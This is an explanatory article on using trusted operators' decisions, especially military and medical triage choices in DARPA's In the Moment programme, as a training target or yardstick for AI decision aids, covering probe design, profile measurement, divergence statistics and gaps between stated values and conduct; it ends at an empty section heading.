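# Human decisions as an ethical baseline for machines: defining, measuring and learning from operator behaviour

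## What it means to use human decisions as an ethical baseline

Using human decisions as an ethical baseline for a machine means recording what trusted people do where no rule settles the matter, then training the machine on that record or testing it against the record. These people are operators, meaning those who make or supervise decisions in a working system: medics, drivers, pilots, air traffic controllers and users of AI agents. The idea is most developed in automated driving, where regulators compare the vehicle with a "competent and careful" human driver, and in medical triage, the sorting of casualties when there is too little help for all of them.

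Two equally competent medics may choose differently when each faces the same two casualties and has time to treat only one. The critical casualty is close to death and would probably die even with treatment. The survivable casualty is less badly hurt, and would probably live with treatment and die without it. One medic treats the survivable casualty because that is more likely to save a life. The other refuses to give up on anyone and treats the critical casualty, who is in the most immediate danger. The two medics may have the same medical knowledge, but they differ in their value ranking, which is the order or weights a person gives to competing considerations. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, gave clinicians a similar choice, with two casualties and five possible courses of action, to measure how strongly each person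 favours saving the most lives.

Clinicians disagree about triage, though not always for ethical reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice*, six emergency physicians judged 26 written cases, and all six made the same decision in only nine. The researchers had picked those cases because an earlier round had not produced a unanimous answer, so the figure exaggerates ordinary disagreement. But in that earlier round, one emergency physician and one physician assistant agreed on just 28 of 50 cases. Some of that disagreement is presumably clinical, since one of them may have misread a case. An ethical baseline matters for any disagreement that remains once everyone has understood the clinical facts correctly.

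### Rules, stated judgements and human performance data

A machine that has to choose between the casualties can get its guidance from written rules, from stated judgements or from human performance data.

Written rules set limits that apply to everyone and that an outsider can check. Under the law of war, only medical reasons, not nationality, justify priority in treatment, according to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). So neither medic may choose a casualty because of their uniform. But the rule does not determine which medic was right, because both acted for a medical reason.

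More detailed rules narrow the gap but don't close it. Triage scales sort casualties into categories, but people apply the same scale differently. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, nurses categorised the same written cases using a version of the South African Triage Scale. Their agreement was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the researchers rated that as poor. In *A day in the life*, a nurse who worked through the Brussels attacks of March 2016 describes a decision that such a scheme leaves to responders. Its last category is for people whose injuries would take up too many resources. Responders reassess them once other victims are stable, but have no instructions on when to start treatment. The nurse says, "That's such a vague boundary. You just need to decide."

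Stated judgements, collected through surveys, interviews and labelled examples, are what people say they would or should do. They come with reasons and can cover cases that have never happened. Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026), in *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, interviewed 26 German physicians, 14 of them military. The physicians justified triage by the number of survivors and held that it should never follow social criteria. On that view, the example is less difficult than it looked, because the survivable casualty comes first.

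But people may not act on the principles they state in an interview. The military physicians in the same study described comradeship as a burden, because a casualty may be someone they had eaten with that day. An interview cannot establish whether that burden ever changes the order in which they treat casualties. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues from the US programme described below tested how far military clinicians put casualties from their own unit first.

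Labelled examples have a different limit, because they establish what an answer would mean but not which answer a medic would give. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) assembled 62 triage scenarios in which each answer carries a label such as "high risk aversion". Each scenario's writer chose the labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them.

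Human performance data are records of what operators did, when, and in what circumstances. They show how strongly operators weighed each side of a trade-off in practice, including tacit considerations, which people act on but cannot fully put into words. But they contain little about operators' reasons. In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, teams of hospital staff ranked the same intensive-care patients under the same guidelines. Their rankings were similar but not identical, and their arguments for a given ranking differed more often. A log of the rankings alone would have left out most of these differences in argument. Performance data also cover only situations that arose, which is a serious gap for rare events such as mass casualties.

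Much of the best evidence comes from choices in simulated scenarios, which fall between stated judgements and performance data. A simulation can reproduce time pressure and missing information, but nobody in it really dies. How much that affects people's choices is an empirical question.

### Evaluation without an answer key

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its answers with agreed ones, called ground truth. People label a set of examples, and the system's accuracy is the share of examples on which its answer matches the label. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, both work this way. Measuring accuracy like this requires one correct label per example, so people have to agree on what it is.

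Suppose ten medics face the two casualties, and seven treat the survivable one. Scoring by majority vote counts the other three as wrong, along with any machine that decides as they do. Researchers can also ask people to discuss each case until they agree, as the six emergency physicians did for all 26 of their cases. That produces a usable answer key, but the key records the outcome of the discussion and loses the original spread of opinion.

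Matt Turek, a programme manager at the US military's research agency DARPA, raised this problem in March 2022, when the agency announced its In the Moment programme. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), he called a decision difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree, there is no right answer, and whoever decides faces time pressure, uncertain facts and conflicting values. He argued that developers of self-driving cars can fix the value of each risk in advance because the rules of the road hardly change, whereas a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next.

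His alternative came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or a tumour ends, so researchers collect outlines from many experts and check whether the algorithm's outline falls within their spread. If it does so over many trials, they call the algorithm comparable to a human expert. Turek proposed the same procedure for decisions. Trusted people work through a set of hard scenarios, and researchers record the distribution of their tendencies. Researchers then give the algorithm the same scenarios and see where its answers fall in that distribution.

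DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the programme's founding document, did not require the trusted people to agree with one another. It also added a separate test in which triage professionals would see unlabelled decisions from a human, an algorithm aligned with human tendencies and a baseline algorithm without that information. They would then choose which decision-maker they would delegate to. Accordingly, Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision, and looks for its basis in human characteristics such as risk tolerance, whereas AI developers more often look to error rates.

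The imaging analogy is weaker than it first appears. Expert outlines of a tumour scatter around a real edge, so an outline inside the scatter is probably near the truth. Nobody has shown that medics' choices scatter around a correct choice, and under Turek's own definition there isn't one. So for the two casualties, a machine's choice that falls inside the spread shows only that the machine decides as some trusted medic would. The spread may also come from very few medics, since DARPA expected a pool of perhaps three to five people for its evaluations.

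The programme's central term is the decision-maker attribute, which DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's decision. DARPA has no fixed list of these attributes. The table also includes two terms used mainly in driving and in the supervision of running systems.

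| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker attribute | A measurable tendency that separates competent people who decide differently | How far a medic favours saving the most lives |
| Probe | A short scenario with fixed options, built so that the choice reveals one attribute | The two casualties |
| Profile | The distribution of a person's choices on one or more attributes over many probes | A medic who usually, but not always, treats the survivable casualty |
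| Alignment score | A number for how closely one decision-maker's choices match another's | A high score for two medics who nearly always choose alike |
| Reference model | A simulated human of a stated standard, put in the same situation as the machine | A simulated careful driver who meets the same hazard as the automated car |
| Intervention | An operator's act of stopping, correcting or taking over from a running system | A medic who overrides the machine's order of treatment |

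An alignment score measures similarity. Two medics who share a prejudice will score well against each other.

### Training target and yardstick

A human baseline is measured human conduct used as a training target or a yardstick. Builders try to make the machine reproduce the target, by training it on examples or instructing it in words, while evaluators compare the finished machine with the yardstick. The founding document of In the Moment allows both uses, since the responses of trusted people may serve to "train, tune, or evaluate" an algorithm. If the same responses are used for both training and evaluation, the test measures little more than memorisation, so evaluators need to keep some probes out of training.

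A machine can succeed at imitating human decisions and still do poorly when measured against them. A machine that copies, without error, the medic who always goes to the critical casualty meets its training target. But if nearly everyone else in the comparison pool treats the survivable casualty, the machine sits at the far edge of the distribution, and a panel drawn from that pool might well refuse to delegate to it. Conversely, a machine that follows a written protocol and has never processed a human decision could land in the middle of the pool.

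Cohn and colleagues tuned decision aids to human profiles and showed the aids' decisions to 32 clinicians and paramedics without revealing the source. How closely an aid matched a participant did not significantly predict how much that participant trusted it. The researchers attributed this partly to their method, including too few probes per attribute and incomplete tuning. Later rounds found a modest link, with McVay and colleagues reporting correlations of a little over 0.2, so the early result may reflect crude measurement more than the absence of a link. It is still a good reason to run both tests, because a high alignment score cannot replace the judgement of the people who would have to rely on the machine.

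*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite split in moral explanations. Just under 300 US adults read pairs of short passages on why an act was or was not wrong, one written by a person and one by the language model GPT-4. Participants who did not know the source rated GPT-4's passages as better on almost every dimension, including virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked which passage came from a computer, they did better than chance. GPT-4's moral writing was therefore rated above the human writing even though it did not pass as human. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its age does not affect the distinction between imitating human moral writing and being rated above it. The human passages were the highest-rated ones from a group of undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, so the study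 does not show that GPT-4 would be rated above other human writers.

### Average, expert and ideal standards

An average standard describes what people in some population typically do, but it can mislead when the population is divided. If half the medics always treat the survivable casualty and half always treat the critical one, a machine that copies the average will choose between them at random, which no medic does. DARPA avoided this by asking developers to match the largest cluster of trusted people in the programme's first phase and a single trusted person in the second. A single person makes sense as the standard when that person carries the responsibility, as the commander of a field hospital does. However, matching the largest cluster leaves out other trusted people only because fewer colleagues agree with them.

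An expert standard selects for competence, and how it does so matters. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, uses 24 specialists. At least two attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the expert baseline, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's performance. A triage study cannot use this method directly, because picking the best attempt requires a score, and the two medics' decisions have none. For expert comparisons in chemistry and biology, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, recommends that developers state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualified them as experts. The same details would help readers of a triage study, who also need to know who decided that these medics were the trusted ones.

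An ideal standard is what someone would decide with full information, enough time and no bias or fatigue. No log contains such a decision, so researchers have to construct one using ethical premises.

These distinctions matter because describing conduct does not endorse it. Some doctors interviewed for *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel* reported that local intermediaries sold coupons for consultations that were supposed to be free for local civilians, so only patients with money got in. A machine trained on an accurate log of who received treatment could learn to prefer patients who can pay, even though the doctors did not value this.

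Sometimes the operator's own preference is questionable. *ALIGN* (2025), a software tool for steering language models towards chosen values, includes a scenario with an injured thief and a less seriously injured person who tried to stop him. Without special instructions, the model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When set to give weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit". A machine could perfectly match a medic who thinks this way, but on a battlefield it would break the rule that only medical reasons authorise priority in treatment. Rules are therefore still needed even where human conduct fills the gaps between them, because they limit which conduct may count as a baseline.

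Using such a baseline is difficult for three reasons. First, the relevant value rankings are partly tacit, so researchers have to infer them from choices, and different rankings can lead to the same choice. Second, measurement is hardest during live work, where the decisions are real but nobody controls the circumstances. In Brussels, for example, some responders had orders to run from a suspected bomb and had to decide whether to leave their patients. Third, people disagree about whether human conduct should be the standard. Even a complete record of what trusted medics do would not establish why a machine should do the same, and the casualties may disagree with the medics about whether it should.

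## Turning an operator's decisions into a measured profile

Researchers build a profile by scoring an operator's choice on each probe and describing how the scores are spread. Cohn and colleagues developed this procedure for medical triage in DARPA's In the Moment program, and they report both failures and successes. DARPA (2022) wanted from the outset an alignment score that would predict end users' trust, so the later studies tested alignment scores against trust ratings.

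### From a decision to a probe

Researchers must define what counts as one decision before they measure anything. After a gunman fired on a concert crowd in the United States in October 2017, the nearby Sunrise Hospital received more than 200 people with penetrating gunshot wounds. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, describe a small team making rapid triage decisions there for several hours. A researcher could count each patient as one decision, or each occasion when a surgeon left one patient for another. Researchers would learn much more from the second count about how willing the surgeons were to break off a treatment.

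Cohn and colleagues divide a decision into three phases. During situational awareness, the operator notices and interprets cues. During plan formulation, the operator generates and compares alternatives. During plan execution, the operator commits to one and adapts it as events change. Different attributes matter at different points. Perception of risk affects how a medic reads the scene, while values and ethical commitments guide the planning and the action. Smith and colleagues add a phase in which the team learns from the incident. They also report that experts differ in how they assess a situation, which option they pick and when they act on it. The triage probes cover only plan formulation. A record of choices does not distinguish a medic who picks a casualty at once from one who picks the same casualty after a long hesitation.

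The scenario also has to specify what the operator knows. If a probe leaves the critical casualty's chances of survival vague, two medics may both treat that casualty, one because they refuse to abandon anyone and the other because they guess the chances are good. Only the first medic is choosing for an ethical reason.

A choice reveals a preference only among the options on offer. Suppose none of the five courses of action in Cohn and colleagues' probe lets the medic spend thirty seconds on the critical casualty and then move to the survivable one. A medic who would have done that has to pick something else, so their recorded choice implies a priority they don't hold.

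Finally, the options have to separate people who are high on the attribute from people who are low on it. Cohn and colleagues concentrated on two attributes. Volume of life is how far a medic favours saving the most lives, and quality of life is how far a medic favours patients who should function well afterwards. To isolate volume of life, the writer has to give the casualties different chances of survival but the same prospects if they survive. Otherwise, the casualty more likely to survive will probably also recover better, and a medic who cares mainly about quality of life will make the same choice as one who wants to save the most lives. For a quality-of-life probe, the writer gives the casualties equal chances of survival and different prospects afterwards.

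Hu and colleagues adapted their scenarios from the forced-choice dilemmas of moral psychology. Cognitive scientists wrote each scenario to test one attribute, although some options were labelled for several. They also tried to make the link between an option and its label obvious to anyone who understood the attribute's definition. That makes the labels easy to check, but a medic may also recognise that a scenario tests fairness and give the fair answer for that reason.

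### From choices to a profile

The simplest profile is a tally. If every probe offers the same three kinds of option, and a medic picks them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the profile is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

Options usually differ from probe to probe, so researchers convert each choice into a score, for example from 0 for the lowest volume of life to 1 for the highest. In Cohn and colleagues' first study, experts assigned the scores. Scoring assumes that the options have a known order and known distances between them. Hu and colleagues treated their options as unordered categories, so they could not use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the answers lie. They counted matching choices instead.

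An average of the scores would lose too much. A medic who always takes a middling option scored 0.5 has the same average as one who alternates between 0 and 1, though a colleague would never confuse the two. Cohn and colleagues therefore keep the whole distribution and estimate it by kernel density estimation, a method that turns a handful of points into a smooth curve. It places a small hump over each observed score and averages the humps:

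f(x) = (1/nh) × [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the medic's scores, K is the shape of each hump (usually a bell curve) and h is the bandwidth, which sets each hump's width.

The bandwidth strongly affects the profile when there are few scores. Suppose a medic's four choices score 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. With bell-shaped humps and a bandwidth of 0.1, the curve peaks at 0.8 and is practically zero at 0.2. With a bandwidth of 0.3, the curve at 0.2 is about a fifth as high as at its peak, although the medic never chose anything near 0.2, and about 27% of the area lies above 1, where no score can fall. Cohn and colleagues do not report their kernel or bandwidth, so a reader cannot tell how much of a profile's shape comes from the medic's choices and how much from the smoothing.

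They adopted the method because they had too little data. Their preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, which is a lot to ask of a working clinician, so they used fewer and smoothed the results. Smoothing makes small samples easier to compare, but it adds no information about the clinician.

### Comparing two profiles

Cohn and colleagues compare profiles by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their own average. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, set out the definition. For profiles P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2:

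JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

D(P, M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the sum runs over the options. The result is 0 for identical profiles and 1 bit for profiles that share no options.

Suppose that the first medic treats the survivable casualty in 70% of cases, treats the critical one in 20% and divides the time between them in 10%. The second medic's shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. So P is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), Q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and M is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Then:

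D(P, M) = 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.0328

D(Q, M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.15) ≈ 0.0304

JSD(P, Q) ≈ 0.0316 bits

Someone tosses a coin to pick one of the two medics, then reveals a single choice that medic made. Knowing which medic it was takes 1 bit of information, and the choice provides 0.0316 bits on average, so one choice is almost no help in identifying who made it.

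The difference can still matter, since over 100 such pairs of casualties the first medic treats 20 more of the survivable ones than the second. If a designer defines the alignment score as 1 minus the divergence, the two medics get 0.97, which sounds like near-perfect agreement. The square root of the divergence, which is a true distance in the mathematical sense, puts them 0.18 apart. Neither figure determines how much difference is acceptable.

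A small divergence also does not mean that the two medics would treat the same casualty. If each chooses independently according to these shares, they pick the same option only 43% of the time. Two medics who both have the first profile would agree 54% of the time. In an extreme case, one medic treats the survivable casualty in the first six probes and the critical one in the last six, while a colleague does the opposite. Their tallies are identical, so their divergence is zero, even though they choose differently in every probe.

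Smith and colleagues measured alignment by whether the AI made the same choice as the participant in a given case. In their pilot study of 263 civilians without medical training, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. People who see only a few of a system's decisions may well judge it by such matches, because they cannot see its profile.

Another difficulty is that two medics with identical tendencies can produce different profiles by chance. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Osán, Bussandri and Lamberti, 2017) gives a formula for the divergence to expect between samples from the same source. The table applies it to two such medics who each answer a number of three-option probes.

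| Choices per medic | Average divergence by chance alone (bits) | Divergence that chance exceeds 5% of the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.024 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.043 |

With 12 choices each, two medics who are exactly alike will on average appear almost twice as far apart as the two in the worked example. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so the upper rows are rough, and smoothed profiles will behave somewhat differently from tallies. Even so, an observed divergence of 0.0316 bits would need about 69 choices from each medic to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

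Richter and colleagues address an easier task, in which the researcher knows both profiles exactly and has to decide which of them produced a series of choices. For a divergence of d bits and an error rate of ε, ln(1/ε)/(d ln 2) choices are enough. With a divergence of 0.0316 bits and a 5% error rate, that comes to 137 choices. Because the formula gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough, it overstates how many are needed, and a rough normal approximation puts the figure nearer 60. By the same approximation, a researcher with 12 choices would name the wrong medic nearly a quarter of the time. Cohn and colleagues' estimate of 30 to 50 probes is therefore not excessive, and would still be too low to tell apart medics as similar as these.

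### The triage studies in order

In the first study, ten participants, a mix of medical professionals and laypeople, worked through three written scenarios. They gave 28 probe responses in total, fewer than three each if that total covers everyone. Experts scored the responses on willingness to deny or withdraw care, priority given to quality of life and priority given to mission success. The researchers plotted the scores, found clusters and concluded that people have distinct decision styles. But each point on the plot is a single response, so one participant's responses could fall into several clusters. The plot is therefore weak evidence that anyone has a stable style.

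A small internal test then compared two kinds of target for the machine, a single number per attribute and a distribution. With single numbers, alignment scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, even for systems whose decisions the team had designed to be ideally aligned. Distributions spread the scores out, and the team used them from then on.

A likely cause of the squeeze is that scoring against a single number penalises a faithful copy of a person whose choices vary. If a medic's choices score 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the target is 0.5, and a machine that reproduces the medic perfectly misses it by 0.5 on every probe.

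A single number per attribute can still work with a different scoring rule. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) sets a target between 0 and 1 for each attribute and counts a response as correct if its labels are closer to the target than those of the other options. A machine can then get a perfect score even when no option is close. But the rule fails for the medic who alternates, because a target of 0.5 is equally far from options at 0 and 1, and the method leaves such ties out of the score.

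In the next study, the one with 32 clinicians and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. Participants worked through text and virtual-reality scenarios, and the team tuned the decision aids to 14 to 16 different targets. The researchers considered about 12 probes per attribute too few. They also concluded that participants often found the scenarios too unclear to apply their own priorities with confidence.

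The table above supports the complaint that there were too few probes. But that isn't evidence for the hypothesis, because the study would have produced the same result if there were no link between alignment and trust.

For the third study, the team made the scenarios clearer. They added TRISS scores, which estimate the severity of an injury from the patient's vital signs, and showed participants the options the decision aid had rejected as well as the one it chose. They also tried a new way of building distributions from few observations. However, they cut each scenario to six probes, even further below their own estimate of 30 to 50.

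This time, alignment on volume of life predicted both trust and willingness to delegate, while alignment on quality of life gave weak or inconsistent results. Because the team changed several things at once, the study cannot show which change produced the improvement. The TRISS scores may partly explain the difference between the two attributes. An estimate of severity helps a medic judge who is likely to survive, but gives little indication of how well that person will function afterwards. Cohn and colleagues maintain that the scores made the scenarios clearer without constraining anyone's judgement. One could test this by giving participants the same probes with and without the scores and checking whether their choices change.

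### Calibration against a reference population

The poor results for quality of life led the team to change how they scored choices. Until then, experts had decided in advance what each option meant. The calibration method instead derives that meaning from the answers of a reference population. Its members complete both the realistic triage probes and simple trade-off tasks that measure each person's level of an attribute. The researchers can then estimate how likely a person with a given level is to choose each option in the probes. When a new medic answers the same probes, the researchers look for the level that best fits the answers.

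Cohn and colleagues describe this step in words. Bayes' rule is the standard way to carry it out:

p(v | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(v) × p(c₁ | v) × … × p(cₙ | v)

Here v is the medic's level on the attribute, c₁ to cₙ are the medic's choices, and p(v) is how common that level is in the reference population.

As an invented example, suppose the survivable casualty in one probe is so obviously the better choice that 90% of medics high on volume of life treat that casualty, and so do 60% of medics low on it. This choice multiplies the odds that a medic is high on volume of life by 1.5. In a harder probe the figures are 70% and 20%, so the same choice multiplies the odds by 3.5 and is much more informative. The method accounts for this difference, whereas an expert who scores "treats the survivable casualty" as 1 in both probes gives them equal weight.

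When the team rescored the third study this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. But they had designed the method after seeing quality of life fail in the same data, so it may fit chance patterns in that dataset, and the finding needs to be tested with new participants. The later trial with 64 military medical staff found a link between alignment and trust, but for other attributes.

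The estimate of 30 to 50 probes was for a profile built from one person's own choices. A calibrated profile also uses information from other people, so it may need fewer. But a medic who reasons unlike anyone in the reference population will still be classed as the nearest familiar type, and six probes are unlikely to reveal the error. Any fault in the simple trade-off tasks will also affect the profiles, because these tasks define the levels to which the method fits everyone else.

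### When a choice changes

Measuring a profile assumes that the operator has stable attributes. Cohn and colleagues define attributes as stable psychological traits and argue that behaviour can shift while the attribute stays the same. In their example, a medic who strongly favours saving the most lives starts with the casualties who have better odds, then turns to the more critical ones once enough lives are safe. The medic's value has not changed, but a researcher who ignored the context would mistake the change in behaviour for inconsistency.

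The argument is partly sound, but if researchers may explain every surprising choice as the same value in a new context, no choice can count against the claim of stability. They need to state in advance which changes of context should alter the choice. In this example, the medic should switch only after the survivable casualties have received care. Switching while several of them are still waiting would be evidence against the profile.

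A single changed choice proves very little. A medic with the shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) who answers the same probe twice, choosing independently each time, will give different answers 46% of the time. Researchers can measure this noise by repeating identical probes, with enough others in between that the medic forgets the first answer. They can detect an effect of context by changing one feature, such as the number of casualties still waiting, and checking whether choices move in the same direction each time. If the medic's values have changed, answers to identical probes weeks or months later should show a lasting shift larger than the noise. Even then, the shift may have occurred because the medic learned a fact, for instance that a certain wound is more survivable than they had thought.

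Cohn and colleagues report no repeat testing of this kind and list the study of profiles over time as future work. Their profiles also can't separate noise from the effects of context. For example, one medic might treat the casualty more likely to survive whenever the gap in survival chances exceeds 30 percentage points, while another decides on impulse. If half the probes have such a gap, both medics may end up with the same even split. Anyone who knew the first medic's rule could predict that medic's decisions, but a machine tuned only to the split would not learn the rule.

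DARPA also treats the matter as open. In *SBIR*, a call for research proposals from August 2025, it still wanted applicants to validate the hypothesis that attributes are "identifiable and measurable". It also wanted models that allow for some people being more consistent than others.

### The designer's choice of attributes

A profile contains only the attributes someone chose to measure, and the researchers in this programme have changed their minds about which to measure.

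| Work | Attributes measured |
|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert, utilitarianism |
| Cohn and colleagues, first study | Denial of care, quality of life, mission success |
| Cohn and colleagues, internal test | Maximization, orthodoxy, sacred values |
| Cohn and colleagues, later studies | Volume of life, quality of life |
| McVay and colleagues | Patients' moral responsibility, affiliation with the medic's own unit, personal safety, searching for more patients or staying with current ones |

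Cohn and colleagues chose their first three attributes in consultation with a retired military surgeon, while Hu and colleagues drew their attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. A listed attribute may still have few scenarios to measure it. Hu and colleagues wrote 21 scenarios for utilitarianism but only three for protocol focus, the tendency to stick to the rules.

An attribute missing from the list still affects the medic's behaviour. Suppose that a medic favours casualties from their own unit, but the researchers measure only volume of life. The medic will look devoted to saving the most lives when the comrade is the survivable casualty, and indifferent to it when the comrade is the critical one. The profile will show a moderate, somewhat erratic interest in saving lives, and a machine tuned to it would copy the erratic behaviour without the loyalty that explains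 it. If the probes never mention anyone's unit, the medic's responses won't reflect that loyalty at all.

If a profile includes quality of life as an attribute, a machine can match a medic who gives it great weight. Cohn and colleagues warn that such a machine might give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities. They want established medical doctrine to limit how far a system may follow any one profile. The profile cannot supply that limit because it records a medic's concern for patients' later functioning and prejudice against disabled people on the same scale.

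## How far stated values and hypothetical choices predict conduct

A profile is useful only if it predicts what an operator does outside the test. Researchers build profiles from operators' stated values and their choices in invented cases, but neither reliably predicts conduct. Operators know only part of what drives their decisions, and many people answer differently when given the same hard case again a few days later. Operators may also act differently when somebody could get hurt.

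### Knowledge that operators cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a face they know from a huge crowd, but usually cannot explain how.

A medic's tacit knowledge can concern facts or values. A medic may see that a casualty is about to collapse without being able to list the signs. They may also give a casualty's chance of survival more weight than their pain without being able to say how much more. Only the second judgement belongs to the medic's value ranking, but someone who watches the medic leave one casualty for another cannot tell whether a sign or a value prompted the move.

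The critical decision method is an interview technique for drawing out such knowledge. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 during a project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. It extends an older method, whose steps appear in *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The interviewer asks for an account of a real incident from beginning to end, builds a timeline of what happened and what the person perceived and thought, then asks detailed questions about particular moments. In Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor's *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (1989), these questions cover the cues that mattered, the distinctions the person drew and how typical the situation seemed.

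An interviewer using this method would ask a medic to describe a day when they left one casualty for another, rather than ask how much they value saving the most lives. The interviewer would keep returning to the moment of the switch, asking what the medic had just seen and whether they had met a case like it before. Klein and colleagues had used the method with firefighters, paramedics and tank platoon leaders. It is good at finding cues. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports 41 cues, sorted into five types, from interviews with 30 experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria.

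The interview method is less suited to measuring how much each cue influences a decision. It also depends on the medic's memory of an incident whose outcome they now know. If a casualty the medic left behind died, the medic may remember the case as having looked hopeless at the time. And because interviewers choose unusual incidents, the answers may not describe how the medic handles an ordinary day.

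Klein's work with commanders also led to his recognition-primed model of decision-making, in which an experienced commander usually recognises the situation as a familiar type, thinks of an action that suits it, imagines carrying it out and goes ahead unless a problem turns up. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, supplemented the interviews with memory tasks and protocol analysis, the close study of people's spoken accounts of their thinking.

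The theory creates a difficulty for probes, in which a medic compares options side by side. A medic who never does that at work has to form a preference to answer, and that preference may have little bearing on which casualty the medic notices and walks towards.

Critical decision interviews are a method of cognitive task analysis, which breaks skilled work down into the judgements it requires. Hu and colleagues drew on such interviews when choosing their attributes. This seems the right use for them, because researchers can learn from an interview about a consideration they had missed, then estimate its weight from people's choices.

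### Reported weights and recovered weights

Policy capturing estimates how much each consideration counts from many decisions at once. The researcher presents a long series of cases, records the cues in each one and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the person's decisions. For a medic who rates each casualty's priority, the model might be:

priority = b₀ + b₁ × (chance that treatment saves them) + b₂ × (pain) + b₃ × (time waiting)

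The medic also reports the weights they think they used, and the researcher compares the two sets. As an invented example, suppose the recovered weights, with every cue on the same scale, are 0.72, 0.12 and 0.06. The chance of being saved then accounts for 80% of the total weight, and the other two cues account for about 13% and 7%. If the medic reported a split of 50%, 30% and 20%, they ranked the most important cue correctly but greatly overstated the influence of the other two.

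Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed research on judgment in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971). They repeatedly found that people overestimated how much they relied on minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones.

Recovered weights can also mislead. If every casualty in the series has roughly the same chance of survival, the regression will give that cue little importance, however much the medic cares about it. A weighted sum may also be the wrong model. In Slovic's *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, an early study of experts, two stockbrokers rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. Both used a good deal of configural processing, meaning the effect of one factor depended on the value of another. A medic does the same if low blood pressure worries them far more in a casualty who is bleeding.

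More recent work on moral choices fits the older findings. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their past violent crimes. The 132 people who completed all five sessions also scored and ranked the features by their influence. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature in a model of the person's choices. The scores differed most from the model among people whose choices were most consistent. These people based their choices on very few features but named others as relevant. The difference between groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they ranked the features. Even so,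 a medic who decides consistently may give a misleading account of how they decide.

Some people may have no weights to report. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Many said that weighting each feature best described their approach, but when asked for the weights, they could only say which features counted more than others. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because a child's loss of a parent seemed enormous regardless of the number. A fixed weight per dependent cannot describe that rule. Some participants also confused the method they had used with the policy they would recommend, so part of the gap between reported and recovered weights may come from people describing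 the policy instead of the method.

Newer tests try to separate these possibilities. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* asked participants to report the weights they believed they had used and whether they had used each of three common shortcuts, then checked both reports against models fitted to their choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, developed a similar test, the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, for decisions that depend on personal preferences. Such tests suit triage because researchers can check whether medics know their own weights without first deciding which weights are correct.

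### When people meet the same hard case again

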